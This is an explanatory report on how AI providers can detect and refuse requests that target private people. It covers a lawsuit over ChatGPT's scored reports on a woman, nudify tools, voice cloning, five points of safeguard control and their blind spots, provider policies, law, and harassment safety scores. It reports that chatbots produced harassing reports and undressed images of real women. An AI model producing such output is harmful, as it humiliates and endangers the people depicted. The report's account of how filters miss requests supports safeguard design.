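# Can AI providers detect and refuse requests that target specific private individuals?

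## What it means to target a private person, and where a provider can step in

Generative AI systems can write text, make and edit pictures, and copy voices. Some people use them against someone they know, such as a former partner, a colleague or a classmate. The companies that run these systems are called providers, and large ones generally forbid this use and run checks meant to stop it. Such use is hard to detect because the checks cover only the prompt and any photo or recording sent with it, and these rarely show who the target is.

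In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in San Francisco. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, her former boyfriend gave ChatGPT his side of their breakup and got back dozens of reports written like clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent a scored report on her to her family, friends, managers and business associates. These are allegations, and Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers worked from the reports and from emails he had copied to her. Dupré, in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, writes that the news site Futurism had found at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. That count includes only cases journalists found, so it is a minimum and doesn't show how common such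 cases are.

In FOX 9's *‘Nudified’ photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change*, a law student named Kelley says that a man her family thought they knew well used a simple AI website to make nude photos and videos of her. The best of these tools need only innocent photos, like the ones she had posted on Facebook. In his files, she found evidence of at least 80 other women. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is the term for pictures like these, which show a real person undressed or in a sexual way, whether genuine or generated, and which someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

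One case involving voice comes from a Maryland high school, where authorities said the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, faked a recording of his principal making racist and antisemitic remarks after the two had discussed Darien's poor work performance (Fortune, 2024). Darien later took a plea deal with a four-month jail sentence, acknowledging the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt, according to Newsday.

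### Who counts as private, and what counts as targeting

A private individual is a real person with no public role that bears on the request. A public figure is a person widely known, or known for a part in some public matter. Whether someone counts as private therefore depends on the request. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, ran a school, and a parent who wants help with a pointed letter about how he ran it is writing about his public role. That role has nothing to do with a request for a picture of him undressed. The forged recording falls in between, because it drew its force from his job, but his name would probably not have been on a list of famous people that a provider might check.

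The target of a request is the real person it would harm, who is usually not the user. The target may therefore have no account with the provider, and often doesn't know the request exists. A request can also have more than one target. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) describes scammers in Martinez, California, who cloned a young woman's voice and persuaded her mother, Deborah Del Mastro, that kidnappers had her. The mother wired thousands of dollars. Both women were targets, because the scammers used the daughter's likeness (a person's recognisable face, body or voice) to take the mother's money. This was fraud, but a harasser would have sent the voice system much the same request, to copy a particular voice and make it speak particular words.

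Harassment means conduct aimed at a particular person that threatens, humiliates or frightens them, or would do so to most people in their place. Laws often require repeated conduct, whereas an AI system mostly handles one request at a time. Doxxing is a form of harassment that involves publishing or compiling someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. In a case that 404 Media reported from court records, a man allegedly posted a woman's name, home address and phone number on a forum for shaming women, next to fake nudes of her, and programmed her personal information into public chatbots. Forum users then harassed her directly.

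A request targets a private person when its output would serve to threaten, humiliate, expose or impersonate them. Naming someone isn't enough, since "Write a toast for Dana's retirement" names a private individual and does her no harm. Harsh language isn't a reliable sign either. When Doe wrote to OpenAI in November 2025 to report her former boyfriend, she gave his name and email address, called him a stalker and described what he had done. She was asking for protection. One of the reports about her, as Edelson PC quotes it, graded her on "Relational Communication Fidelity". Anyone skimming the two documents for accusations against a named person would flag Doe's email and might well mistake the report for a human resources document.

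### Three separate judgements

To refuse such a request for the right reason, a system has to judge whether the request involves a real person, whether that person is private, and whether the use is hostile or lacks their consent. Any one of these can be clear while the others are uncertain.

The request "Write the cruellest message a jilted husband could send to his wife, Maren" is obviously hostile, but Maren may be a character in a novel or the user's real wife. A user who asks "Make a picture of Tom Keller, who lives in my town, being led away in handcuffs" has said that Keller is real, and the picture is plainly unkind. But Keller could be the mayor, and people have long drawn unkind pictures of public officials. In "Copy the voice in this voicemail from my aunt so it can read my daughter a story", the aunt is real and almost certainly private, but nothing in the request shows whether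 she agreed to have her voice copied.

A system doesn't always need all three answers. A check that recognises a photograph of a real adult, together with an instruction to undress her, has enough to refuse without any idea who she is. That would have covered Kelley. A provider can apply the same rule to a senator and a law student, so it loses nothing by not knowing which of them is in the photo. (It does lose something else: a woman who wants such an edit of her own picture gets a refusal too.)

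Targeting is hard to detect when the content is innocuous. A picture of a man drinking beer in the sun is harmless unless he is off sick and the user means to send it to his manager, and a provider cannot learn either fact from the picture alone.

### One request, five points of control

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's portrait from their firm's staff page and asks a chatbot to show her slumped drunk over her desk, for the team chat. The provider can step in at several points, but nearly all of these interventions have to be automatic because of the volume of images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

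The first safeguard is the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. A chat model works from the whole conversation, so if the user has spent twenty minutes complaining about this colleague, the complaints are part of what it responds to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document on the risks and tests of its picture tool, describes a language model checking each request against policy before it goes to the image generator. The weakness is that the model can't verify what the user writes, such as a claim that the colleague is in on the joke.

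The prompt classifier runs next. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt, upload or output as allowed or not, and the prompt classifier labels the text of the request. "My colleague", "drunk" and "team chat" together are a fairly good reason to block the request. But users often don't say why they want a picture, and then the text describes a comic scene without referring to anyone in particular.

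When a provider checks uploads, it also sees the photo, which is good evidence that a real person is involved. It can check the photo by hash matching, which compares the file's digital fingerprint with those of images that reviewers have already identified as illegal, or with a classifier, which estimates whether a new image is of a forbidden type. OpenAI uses both to detect images of child sexual abuse. Neither would flag a staff portrait or Kelley's Facebook photos, which are on no list and show nothing wrong. The harm comes from combining the photo with the instruction, which is presumably why OpenAI also analyses the two together to look for malicious edits.

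An output check reviews the finished text, picture or audio before the user receives it. Because it examines the actual result, it can catch a picture that came out worse than the prompt suggested. It can't see what the user does next, and it may not cover every aspect of the output. OpenAI lists video frames and audio transcripts among the material it runs through safety models for its video system Sora 2. A transcript of the Maryland recording would have shown racist remarks, but a transcript of a daughter begging her mother for help would show nothing forbidden, because a transcript doesn't record whose voice speaks the words.

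The last place a provider can step in is account review, which can cover weeks of requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) argues for this review because one message may look harmless while a pattern across conversations does not. Automated tools flag an account, then trained staff read the flagged material in context and can ban the user, who can appeal. Bans are the exception, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists the usual responses as a warning or a blocked reply. On the same page, OpenAI invites outsiders to report shared chats, but this is of limited use to a target who has received only the output.

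Of the five places where a provider can step in, review has the fullest evidence, but it happens after the user has the output. It can also go wrong. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's automated system shut down the boyfriend's account on August 28, 2025, under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons". Staff rejected his appeal the same day but restored the account the next day. He then emailed the safety team a link to one of the reports on Doe, with her full name in it, and the team answered with advice about logging in. When Doe herself wrote to OpenAI that November, she received a reply from a support address calling her report "extremely serious and troubling", then heard nothing more.

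OpenAI has said that it was first informed of the situation on April 8, 2026, and suspended the account that day (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the November reply. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, which should be more informative than either side's summary. If the complaint is broadly right, the failure had little to do with detection, because OpenAI had the target's name, a sample of the material and a plea from the target herself.

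### How to score a safeguard

Four terms recur in any measurement of these checks. The toy example below shows how they differ, using ten invented requests and an invented system that handles them.

| Request | Do the rules allow it? | System's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undress my neighbour in this photo | No | Blocks | Caught |
| Write a text that will make my ex afraid to go to work | No | Blocks | Caught |
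| Clone my boss's voice and have him confess to theft | No | Blocks | Caught |
| Write a clinical report on my ex's dishonesty for her family | No | Answers | Missed |
| Draft my statement for a restraining order against my ex | Yes | Blocks | False refusal |
| Write a stalker's letter for my crime novel | Yes | Blocks | False refusal |
| Write a toast for Dana's retirement | Yes | Answers | Correct |
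| Remove the lamp post behind my sister | Yes | Answers | Correct |
| Explain what counts as stalking in law | Yes | Answers | Correct |
| Write a firm letter to my landlord about the leak | Yes | Answers | Correct |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard catches. Four of the ten requests are harmful and the system blocks three of them, so its recall is 75%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. The system blocks five requests, three of them harmful, so its precision is 60%. A false refusal occurs when the system blocks a request that the provider's own rules allow, as it does with two of the six permitted requests. Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful requests than four in ten, which by itself lowers precision.

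Recall is the harder figure to measure. It is easy to compute here because the table labels all ten requests correctly. In real traffic, the fourth request might pass for an ordinary document, and nobody would count it as a miss until the woman's family received the email.

Providers therefore rely on adversarial test sets, which are collections of prompts written to provoke violations. Failure rates on these sets don't show how often ordinary use goes wrong, because most people aren't trying to make forbidden pictures. On one set, OpenAI found that 1.09% of prompts to its main Images 2.5 model ended in a forbidden picture that the user would have received. The company warns that its figures do not reflect how often such prompts come up in normal use, so multiplying that rate by 4 billion images a week would not give a meaningful count of forbidden pictures.

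### Models that run elsewhere

All five points of control are part of a service that the provider runs. Some companies also release open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run on their own machine. A downloaded model still has its training to refuse, though whoever holds the weights can alter it. The provider's classifiers, output checks and account reviews stay on its servers and don't cover downloaded copies.

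OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers open models built to classify content. The company did not intend them as chatbots, but accepted that people could use them that way, so it tested how safely they behave in conversation. Testing before release is nearly the last thing a provider can do to make an open model safer, because it can't see how people use the copies they download.

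A provider also cannot refuse requests made to another company's service. The man who made the pictures of Kelley used a small website, so even a perfect refusal from ChatGPT would have made no difference to her. Loller (2026) reported that three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in March 2026, claiming that its image tools turned real photos of them into sexually explicit pictures. If they are right, xAI could have put checks on those tools.

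## Provider rules for private people and public figures

Providers that run their own services must decide which rules their checks enforce, and they disagree about whether a person's fame should matter.

Before March 2025, OpenAI generated images with its DALL·E models, which had technical measures meant to prevent any image of a public figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a new policy, intended to leave room for satire, education and political speech. Users could now depict adult public figures, within the same limits on violent, hateful and erotic images that applied to edits of uploaded photos, and public figures could opt out. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18.

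Google Cloud still lists a "Celebrity" filter for developers who use its video model Veo. The filter rejects photorealistic depictions of a "prominent person", except for approved projects on an allowlist.

All of this is about famous people. Private people, such as a law student or a school secretary, rely instead on the general bans on harassment and sexual imagery that cover everyone.

### What the current policies forbid

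OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dates that policy to November 12, 2026. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older.

Meta's rules are spread over several documents. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who uses Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024. *Bullying and Harassment*, part of the *Community Standards*, covers posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The *Community Standards* also apply to AI-generated content.

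| Provider | Harassment | Intimate imagery | Likeness and impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| Google | "Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others" | Nothing that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery" | No impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" |
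| Anthropic | "Shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals" | Bans the images and "tools designed to produce it" | No impersonation to mislead; disclosed parody allowed |
| SpaceXSI | "stalking, doxing, or phishing"; no use of the word harassment | "Undressing or nudifying real persons" | "Deceptively impersonating a real person"; no portrayal in a false light |
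| Meta | Llama 3: "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals" | Posts: no derogatory sexualised content, drawn or digitally made | Llama 3: no impersonation "without consent, authorization, or legal right" |

Of the harassment bans, only Meta's rules for posts depend on whether the target is famous. Google's ban is the widest because it covers insulting others. Read literally, that includes a rude limerick about a prime minister, though Google allows for exceptions on artistic and other grounds. xAI's policy would prohibit a series of cruel messages about a colleague only if they counted as "abusive activity", a phrase that is open to interpretation.

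OpenAI's likeness rule prohibits using a person's likeness without their consent in a way that could be mistaken for real. A photorealistic picture of a colleague drunk at her desk, made without her consent, breaks the rule. A cartoon of the same scene doesn't, because viewers wouldn't mistake it for real. Only the harassment ban could stop the cartoon, and to apply that ban the provider has to work out that the user means to humiliate her.

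OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also cover something close to the scored reports on Jane Doe. OpenAI forbids "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior", and Anthropic forbids scoring people on their trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent. Doe's former boyfriend made his reports under an earlier version of OpenAI's policy. Providers can apply a rule like this more easily than a ban on harassment, because they can see a score in the output without knowing what the user intends to do with it.

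Small changes in wording can make a rule much harder to argue around. In January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbade depicting people "in a pornographic manner". A year later, as *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) recounts, users were uploading women's photos to xAI's chatbot Grok and asking it to undress them, and it sometimes produced images of the women in small bikinis. A user could argue that a bikini isn't pornography. That argument is much harder to make under the August 2026 version, which forbids altering a real person's image to show them in "an intimate or sexual context". But the old wording already plainly covered explicit pictures, and users got those anyway, so the wording wasn't the main problem.

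### Which rules have a check behind them

Google publishes the clearest list of named checks. For its image models, Google Cloud distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by a safety filter. A refusal usually returns a text reply, while a block can be traced by the developer to a category. The "Celebrity" category applies to both the prompt and the output image. "Personal information" covers details in the prompt, such as a home address, and "People/Face" covers any person in the output when the request's settings don't allow people.

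The last two categories can protect a private individual because neither depends on fame. But "People/Face" is no use to a service whose customers want pictures of people, and a user can avoid the other by describing a neighbour without giving her address. No category covers harassment of a private adult, so such a request has to trigger a general filter, such as those for sexual or toxic content. The request for the colleague slumped over her desk would probably trigger none of them, leaving only the model's own judgement to stop it.

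OpenAI relies more on judgement. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 treats political, sexual and other sensitive deepfakes of real people as policy violations. To enforce this rule, OpenAI again uses a model that judges requests and pictures against policy. This is far more flexible than a list of names, but it is hard for outsiders to evaluate how well it works on sensitive deepfakes. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5, it put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a residual category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so its results contain no separate figure for them.

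In March 2025 OpenAI described a narrower check, a classifier that sorts uploaded images into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. This is enough to enforce a ban on editing images to undress anyone.

For text, the policies mostly describe enforcement in general terms. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use, and real-time safeguards can block an output, but the programmes Anthropic names for adjusting those safeguards concern cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, mentions automated systems and human review to detect attempts to use someone's image without consent. xAI bans undressing people, but its policy names no filter for enforcing the ban. Meta describes comparing photos to confirm that they show the same person, but this check is for users who want personalised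 pictures of themselves.

### The case for an opt-out list

A block on depicting public figures requires somebody to decide who counts as one. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company shouldn't judge who is "important enough". She wanted the same rules to apply to everyone. OpenAI would keep an opt-out list, so that anyone its models could depict could decide for themselves whether to allow it.

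Jang supported this with a more general argument about caution. Broad restrictions feel safe, she wrote, because the harms are easy to picture, while nobody notices the jokes and useful pictures that never get made. She thought people shouldn't have to show that small everyday benefits outweigh a hypothetical worst case. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested other motives too, including competition from xAI's more permissive tools and political pressure over content moderation. Those motives may well have played a part, but they wouldn't make her argument wrong.

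The argument for an opt-out is fairly strong for famous people. Any threshold for fame will misclassify someone, and a senator probably has staff who would learn about an opt-out and file the form. However, a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could.

A private person is much less likely than a public figure to know that they might need to opt out. Kelley, the Minnesota law student, had no reason to look for an opt-out list until she learned of the pictures. An opt-out protects only people who foresee this kind of abuse, and most of its targets do not.

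Even if a private person knows about the opt-out list and signs up, adding her name does very little, because the model probably can't draw her from her name alone. It needs a photo, and users usually upload photos without names attached. To honour her choice, the provider would have to compare the face in every upload with the faces of everyone who had opted out. People who want to be left alone would have to submit photos of their faces, and the provider would have to run face recognition on everybody else. Once users can upload photos, Jang's phrase "anyone who can be depicted by our models" includes practically the whole population, and her post doesn't explain how a list would work on that scale. The addendum offers the opt-out only to "public figures", and a reader commenting on the post rightly asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

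Private people lost nothing when OpenAI dropped its old block, because it had never covered them. Their protection comes from the limits on what users may do with a photo, and the opt-out doesn't change those limits.

OpenAI has since moved partly away from the position Jang defended. Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sora video app required ordinary users to record themselves before others could make videos of them, but let people depict many celebrities and historical figures without explicit consent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports that the company paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate, and said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. Neither of the 2026 system cards for ChatGPT's image tools mentions an opt-out, so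 it isn't clear whether the opt-out list still applies to those tools.

### People who are public for one purpose

A useful idea from American defamation law is that someone with a public role can still be a private individual. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned a magazine that had falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a communist after he represented a family suing a policeman who had killed their son. Gertz had written books and served on civic bodies, but the Supreme Court held that he was a private individual and didn't have to meet the demanding standard of proof that public figures face.

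In *Gertz*, the Court gave two reasons for treating public figures differently. They usually have better access to the media to answer false claims, and they have usually chosen to expose themselves to scrutiny. The Court also recognised limited-purpose public figures, who enter or are drawn into a particular controversy and become public figures only for the issues it raises. *Gertz* concerns damages after publication, so it doesn't determine what a chatbot should refuse. But the idea transfers well, because it focuses on how a request relates to the person's public role.

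Meta has tried to write a similar rule for posts. According to Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), the company then counted as public anyone who held an elected or politically appointed government post, had 100,000 followers, or had featured in the headline or preview of five news items within two years. Its staff noted that the 100,000 threshold had no documented rationale and recommended raising it to a million. They also recommended a new category of "limited scope" public figures for activists, journalists and people who become famous involuntarily. Meta now uses both the higher threshold and the new category.

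Under the 2020 rule, a town councillor was a public figure because she held elected office. The current rule covers only state and national officials, so she counts as private unless she has a large following or substantial news coverage. She can then report a post that attacks her character or ability, and Meta's rule against such claims has exceptions for criminal allegations and business reviews but none for local politics. This would be a bad rule for an AI provider to copy. A chatbot should write a satirical poem about her vote to close the library, because the vote is part of her public role, unlike her home address.

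A teacher whom everyone in town knows is closer to Gertz, who was respected locally but not widely famous. As with the Maryland principal, parents can complain about how the teacher does his job, but a request for a page of jokes about his divorce has nothing to do with that job.

Someone who went viral last week is harder to classify. Five headlines can appear in an afternoon, so a count of news articles would make her a public figure almost at once. A model trained before the clip appeared may have no information about her, while one that can search the web will find extensive coverage and could easily treat it as permission. The limited-purpose test works better because it lets people discuss and mock what she did in the clip but keeps her employer, her children and her body private. It also allows her to become a private person again as the episode fades.

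A crime victim may have as much coverage, but neither of the Court's reasons fits her well, because she didn't choose the attention and may have no good way to answer back. Meta protects everyone, famous or not, from attacks based on their experience of sexual assault and from claims that they are lying about being a victim of a violent tragedy. A provider could apply the same rule by refusing to write a post that calls a shooting survivor a paid actor, while still helping a student summarise the survivor's testimony.

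Free-expression experts whom Facebook consulted warned against allowing only content that contributes to public debate, since people also gossip, tease and complain. A chatbot that required a public purpose for every unkind remark about a minor celebrity would be very irritating to use. Contribution to public debate works better as a reason to allow criticism of someone's public role than as a requirement for every request. When a request doesn't concern a public role, the provider still needs some sign of harm before refusing it.

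Meta can also hear from the target what is wrong with a post, whereas an AI provider can't consult the target when a user requests an image. Meta removes several kinds of post about private adults, including "unwanted manipulated imagery", only when the target reports them. By then the target has seen the post and can explain what is wrong with it.

### What the law requires

Laws on intimate images can apply to making the image, publishing it, or supplying the tool used to make it. A provider that only returns an image to its user may have no publishing duties, while a social network with a built-in image generator has to consider all three acts.

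The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act, was signed in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Covered platforms are mainly services that host what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

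The removal duty begins only after an image is published and someone complains. It doesn't require an image generator to refuse any request, and it can't help a woman whose pictures stay in a man's private files. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, covers making such forgeries as well as sharing them. It would let victims sue people who knowingly produce or solicit them, with damages of $150,000 to $250,000. It targets the person who makes the picture, not the company whose model he used.

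Britain has gone further in restricting the creation of intimate fakes. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, with effect from February 2026. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers publishing, and requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal intimate images and to remove them once they know of them. The government also added an offence to its Crime and Policing Bill for making or supplying tools designed to undress people in images. This offence clearly targets websites sold for that purpose, but its application to a general image model that somebody misuses is less clear. UK offences often start on a date that ministers set after an Act passes, so suppliers have to check the start date as well as the text.

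The European Union has come closest to imposing a duty to refuse. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the AI Act would ban AI systems that produce nonconsensual intimate imagery, with compliance required by December 2, 2026. According to the Parliament, the ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such imagery. The second part matters most for large providers, because a general-purpose image tool with weak checks could break the law even if its terms of use forbid undressing people in images. Settling what counts as "reasonable" will presumably take some years and a few court cases.

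Separate EU rules cover publishing. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to act on notices of illegal content, and a 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making manipulated intimate images and then sharing them publicly. Governments can also block a service, as Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily did with Grok in January 2026 over its sexual images (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

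These rules on intimate images leave out most of what a harasser might ask for. They wouldn't have required ChatGPT to refuse to write the clinical reports on Jane Doe, or a voice service to refuse to clone the Maryland principal's voice. Targets can sometimes use older laws on defamation, fraud or stalking afterwards, but whether the system refuses such a request depends mostly on the provider's own rules and how well it applies them.

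## Text requests that name the target

When a user names the person they want to write about, a language model has up to four kinds of evidence: the name, which it may recognise from its training data; any personal details the user adds, such as a job or a street; the requested action, such as writing a letter or a post; and any reason the user gives. The name usually reveals very little about a private individual, although it looks like the most useful of these.

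### What a model can learn from a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, responds to familiar and unfamiliar names. The researchers took names from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about them, such as the birthplace, date of birth and teams of 7,487 sports players. They sorted the names into known and unknown by how accurately the model answered, and found patterns in its internal activity that accompany each group.

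They also looked at these patterns in similar sentences about real and invented things. One sentence said that Sony "is known for its electronics and entertainment products", and another said that the Glibberthorn, an invented plant, "is known for its healing properties".

A model's internal activity can therefore show whether a name is familiar. But a neighbour and a character the user invented this morning will probably both be unfamiliar, because neither appears in the training data. An unfamiliar name can also belong to someone who isn't a private individual. Even the players unfamiliar to Gemma were in Wikidata, so they had at least some public career.

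A model can also mistake a private person for a celebrity with the same name. If the user's neighbour shares a name with a famous footballer, the model might treat cruel jokes about the neighbour as jokes about the footballer.

Personal details are better evidence than a name alone that the target is a real person. A user who writes that Martin Sayle lives upstairs and works nights is probably describing a real man, although a novelist might give a character the same details. A phone number or a link to his social media account is stronger evidence, because writers rarely need real contact details for a fictional character.

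Often the model doesn't need to know whether the person is real. It can write a birthday poem for Martin either way. It does matter for the cruel message to Maren, which would be fine in a novel but abusive if someone sent it to her. The model can ask what the message is for, or write it as part of a scene in which Maren reads it and reacts. A novelist can use the scene, but it is much less convenient for a husband who wants a message to paste into a text.

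### Five requests about one neighbour

Suppose Martin lives above the user and runs a small plumbing business. The table lists five requests about him and a reasonable response to each.

| Request | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write to my landlord about Martin Sayle drumming after midnight | Write it | The landlord can deal with the problem |
| Write a roast for Martin Sayle's 50th birthday party | Write it, with jokes a friend would make | Martin will be there |
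| Write a one-star review of Martin Sayle's plumbing, since he left my sink leaking | Write it | It concerns his business and the user's own experience |
| Write a post telling the residents' group that Martin Sayle steals parcels; he doesn't, but I want him gone | Refuse | The user says that the accusation is false |
| Write forty insults to Martin Sayle for me to send from different accounts | Refuse | The number of messages and the use of several accounts |

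As with the toast for Dana, the name alone is no reason to refuse. The roast may well use harsher language than the false post, which could be polite.

The complaint and the review both describe something that happened to the user. The review also concerns Martin's business, the one part of his life he offers to the public. If the user wanted to add that Martin's wife had left him, the model should leave that out because it has nothing to do with the sink.

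The roast is acceptable mainly because Martin will hear it among friends. Sharing the same jokes in the residents' group, without him, would be closer to bullying. A model can't check where the jokes will be shared, but most people who ask for a birthday roast presumably want one, so it should write the roast and leave out his divorce.

In the fourth request, the user admits that the accusation is false, which few people will do. Without the admission, the request looks the same as one from a resident who saw Martin take a parcel, and the model can't check whether the user is telling the truth. It could help the user write down what they saw, and when, for the building manager or the police, without calling Martin a thief. This still gives an honest resident most of the help they need, and it leaves a liar to make up the details.

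Any one of the forty insults might be milder than a line in the roast. The number and the different accounts make the request abusive, because together they let one user look like a crowd and reach Martin after he has blocked them. They also make it fairly clear that Martin is real, since nobody can send messages to a fictional character. A novelist might want forty insults on the page but wouldn't need accounts to send them from. (A model can miss the number if the user builds up the abuse over many turns.)

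A model should give more weight to a stated purpose when that purpose is bad. People have little reason to claim falsely that they want to drive a neighbour out, whereas anyone can say a message is for a novel. The model should still allow for people who are only venting. If someone writes "I hate this man" and then asks for a letter to the landlord, the model should write the letter.

### Older classifiers that looked for a target

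Researchers were trying to detect the target of abuse before chatbots became common. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). Its creators believed it was the first dataset to label both the type and the target of offence in social media posts.

According to *SOLID* (2020), which introduced a larger successor dataset, the labels record whether a tweet is offensive, whether an offensive tweet attacks a target or merely contains swearing, and whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. Attacks on a group over its ethnicity, religion or another shared characteristic count as hate speech.

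*Identifying and Categorizing Offensive Language in Social Media* (2021) reports that 2,507 of OLID's 14,100 tweets attack an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 some other target. Another 551 are offensive without a target, and the remaining 9,460 are not offensive.

OLID's creators tried standard classifiers of the time on these labels and called the task "challenging, yet doable". *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition built on the dataset, for which about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results. OLID's test set has 213 tweets with a target, and 100 of them attack an individual. A classifier that always answered "individual" would have been right 47% of the time, so a useful system had to do clearly better. With only 100 such tweets, the test could give only a rough estimate of recall on attacks against individuals.

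The labels also don't show whether an individual is private. One tweet that OLID labels as an attack on an individual begins with two placeholders for account names, followed by "Go home you're drunk!!!" The target could be a senator or a classmate. Half of the tweets came from searches for political keywords, according to *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025), so many of the individuals were probably politicians.

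Another problem for AI providers is that OLID contains finished posts, not requests. A classifier trained on tweets could easily let through "Write forty insults to Martin Sayle" because the request doesn't itself insult him.

Language models that apply a written policy have largely replaced classifiers that use fixed labels. For example, OpenAI's open models for classifying content apply a policy that the operator supplies. An operator can write a rule that allows jokes about a mayor's budget but forbids jokes about a neighbour's divorce, and can revise it the next day. Adding the same distinction to OLID would require annotators to relabel its offensive tweets. However, a language model still has to infer from the text whether the person is a mayor or a neighbour, and the text may not show it.

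### How current models score on harassment

OpenAI tests its models on conversations based on difficult examples from real use. It runs the model without the surrounding safeguards and scores it by the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI used to report a separate score for threatening harassment. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for the user, scored 0.803. An older model called o3 scored 0.672, which means it gave a forbidden response in about a third of the test conversations.

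By May 2026, OpenAI no longer reported a separate score for harassment. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merges harassment and hate into one category, called "hate", because the two overlapped. A slur against immigrants and a threat to a former girlfriend now count towards the same score, although OLID had separated attacks on groups from attacks on individuals.

The merged scores are mostly high. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported scores between 0.982 and 1.000 for its three models. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported scores of 0.982 and 0.965 for updated versions of two of them.

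Small differences between scores mean little. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 in the May card and 1.000 in the August card. The August card lists later updates to that model separately, so a change in the test or its grading probably explains most of the rise. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards. The test may also be small, since scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 match zero, one and two failures in 57 conversations.

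These scores don't separate private individuals from public figures or fictional characters. OpenAI based the conversations on real use, so some presumably concern real private people, but a model could do badly on those and still score well overall.

OpenAI has also estimated how often responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations without images, had the model write a new final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would break the policy, and found no significant change from GPT-5.5.

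This estimate is more useful because it separates harassment from hate and doesn't rely on unusually hard prompts. But most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so a low rate across all of them doesn't show recall, the share of harassing requests the model refused. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare violations. The labeling could easily miss a document like the clinical reports on Jane Doe.

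Newer models seem to be at least as good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, so the Astra results already describe an older model.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does about as well as its earlier models on prompts related to its *Usage Policy*, which bans harassment. Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. This could help with the accusation against Martin, where the model needs details of what the user saw before it writes anything. These results combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show how the model treats private, public or invented targets.

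*AgentHarm* (2024) tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. An agent could send the forty insults as well as write them. Harassment is one of the benchmark's 11 categories, each with ten basic tasks. Variations bring the total to 440 tasks, which involve three or four tools on average.

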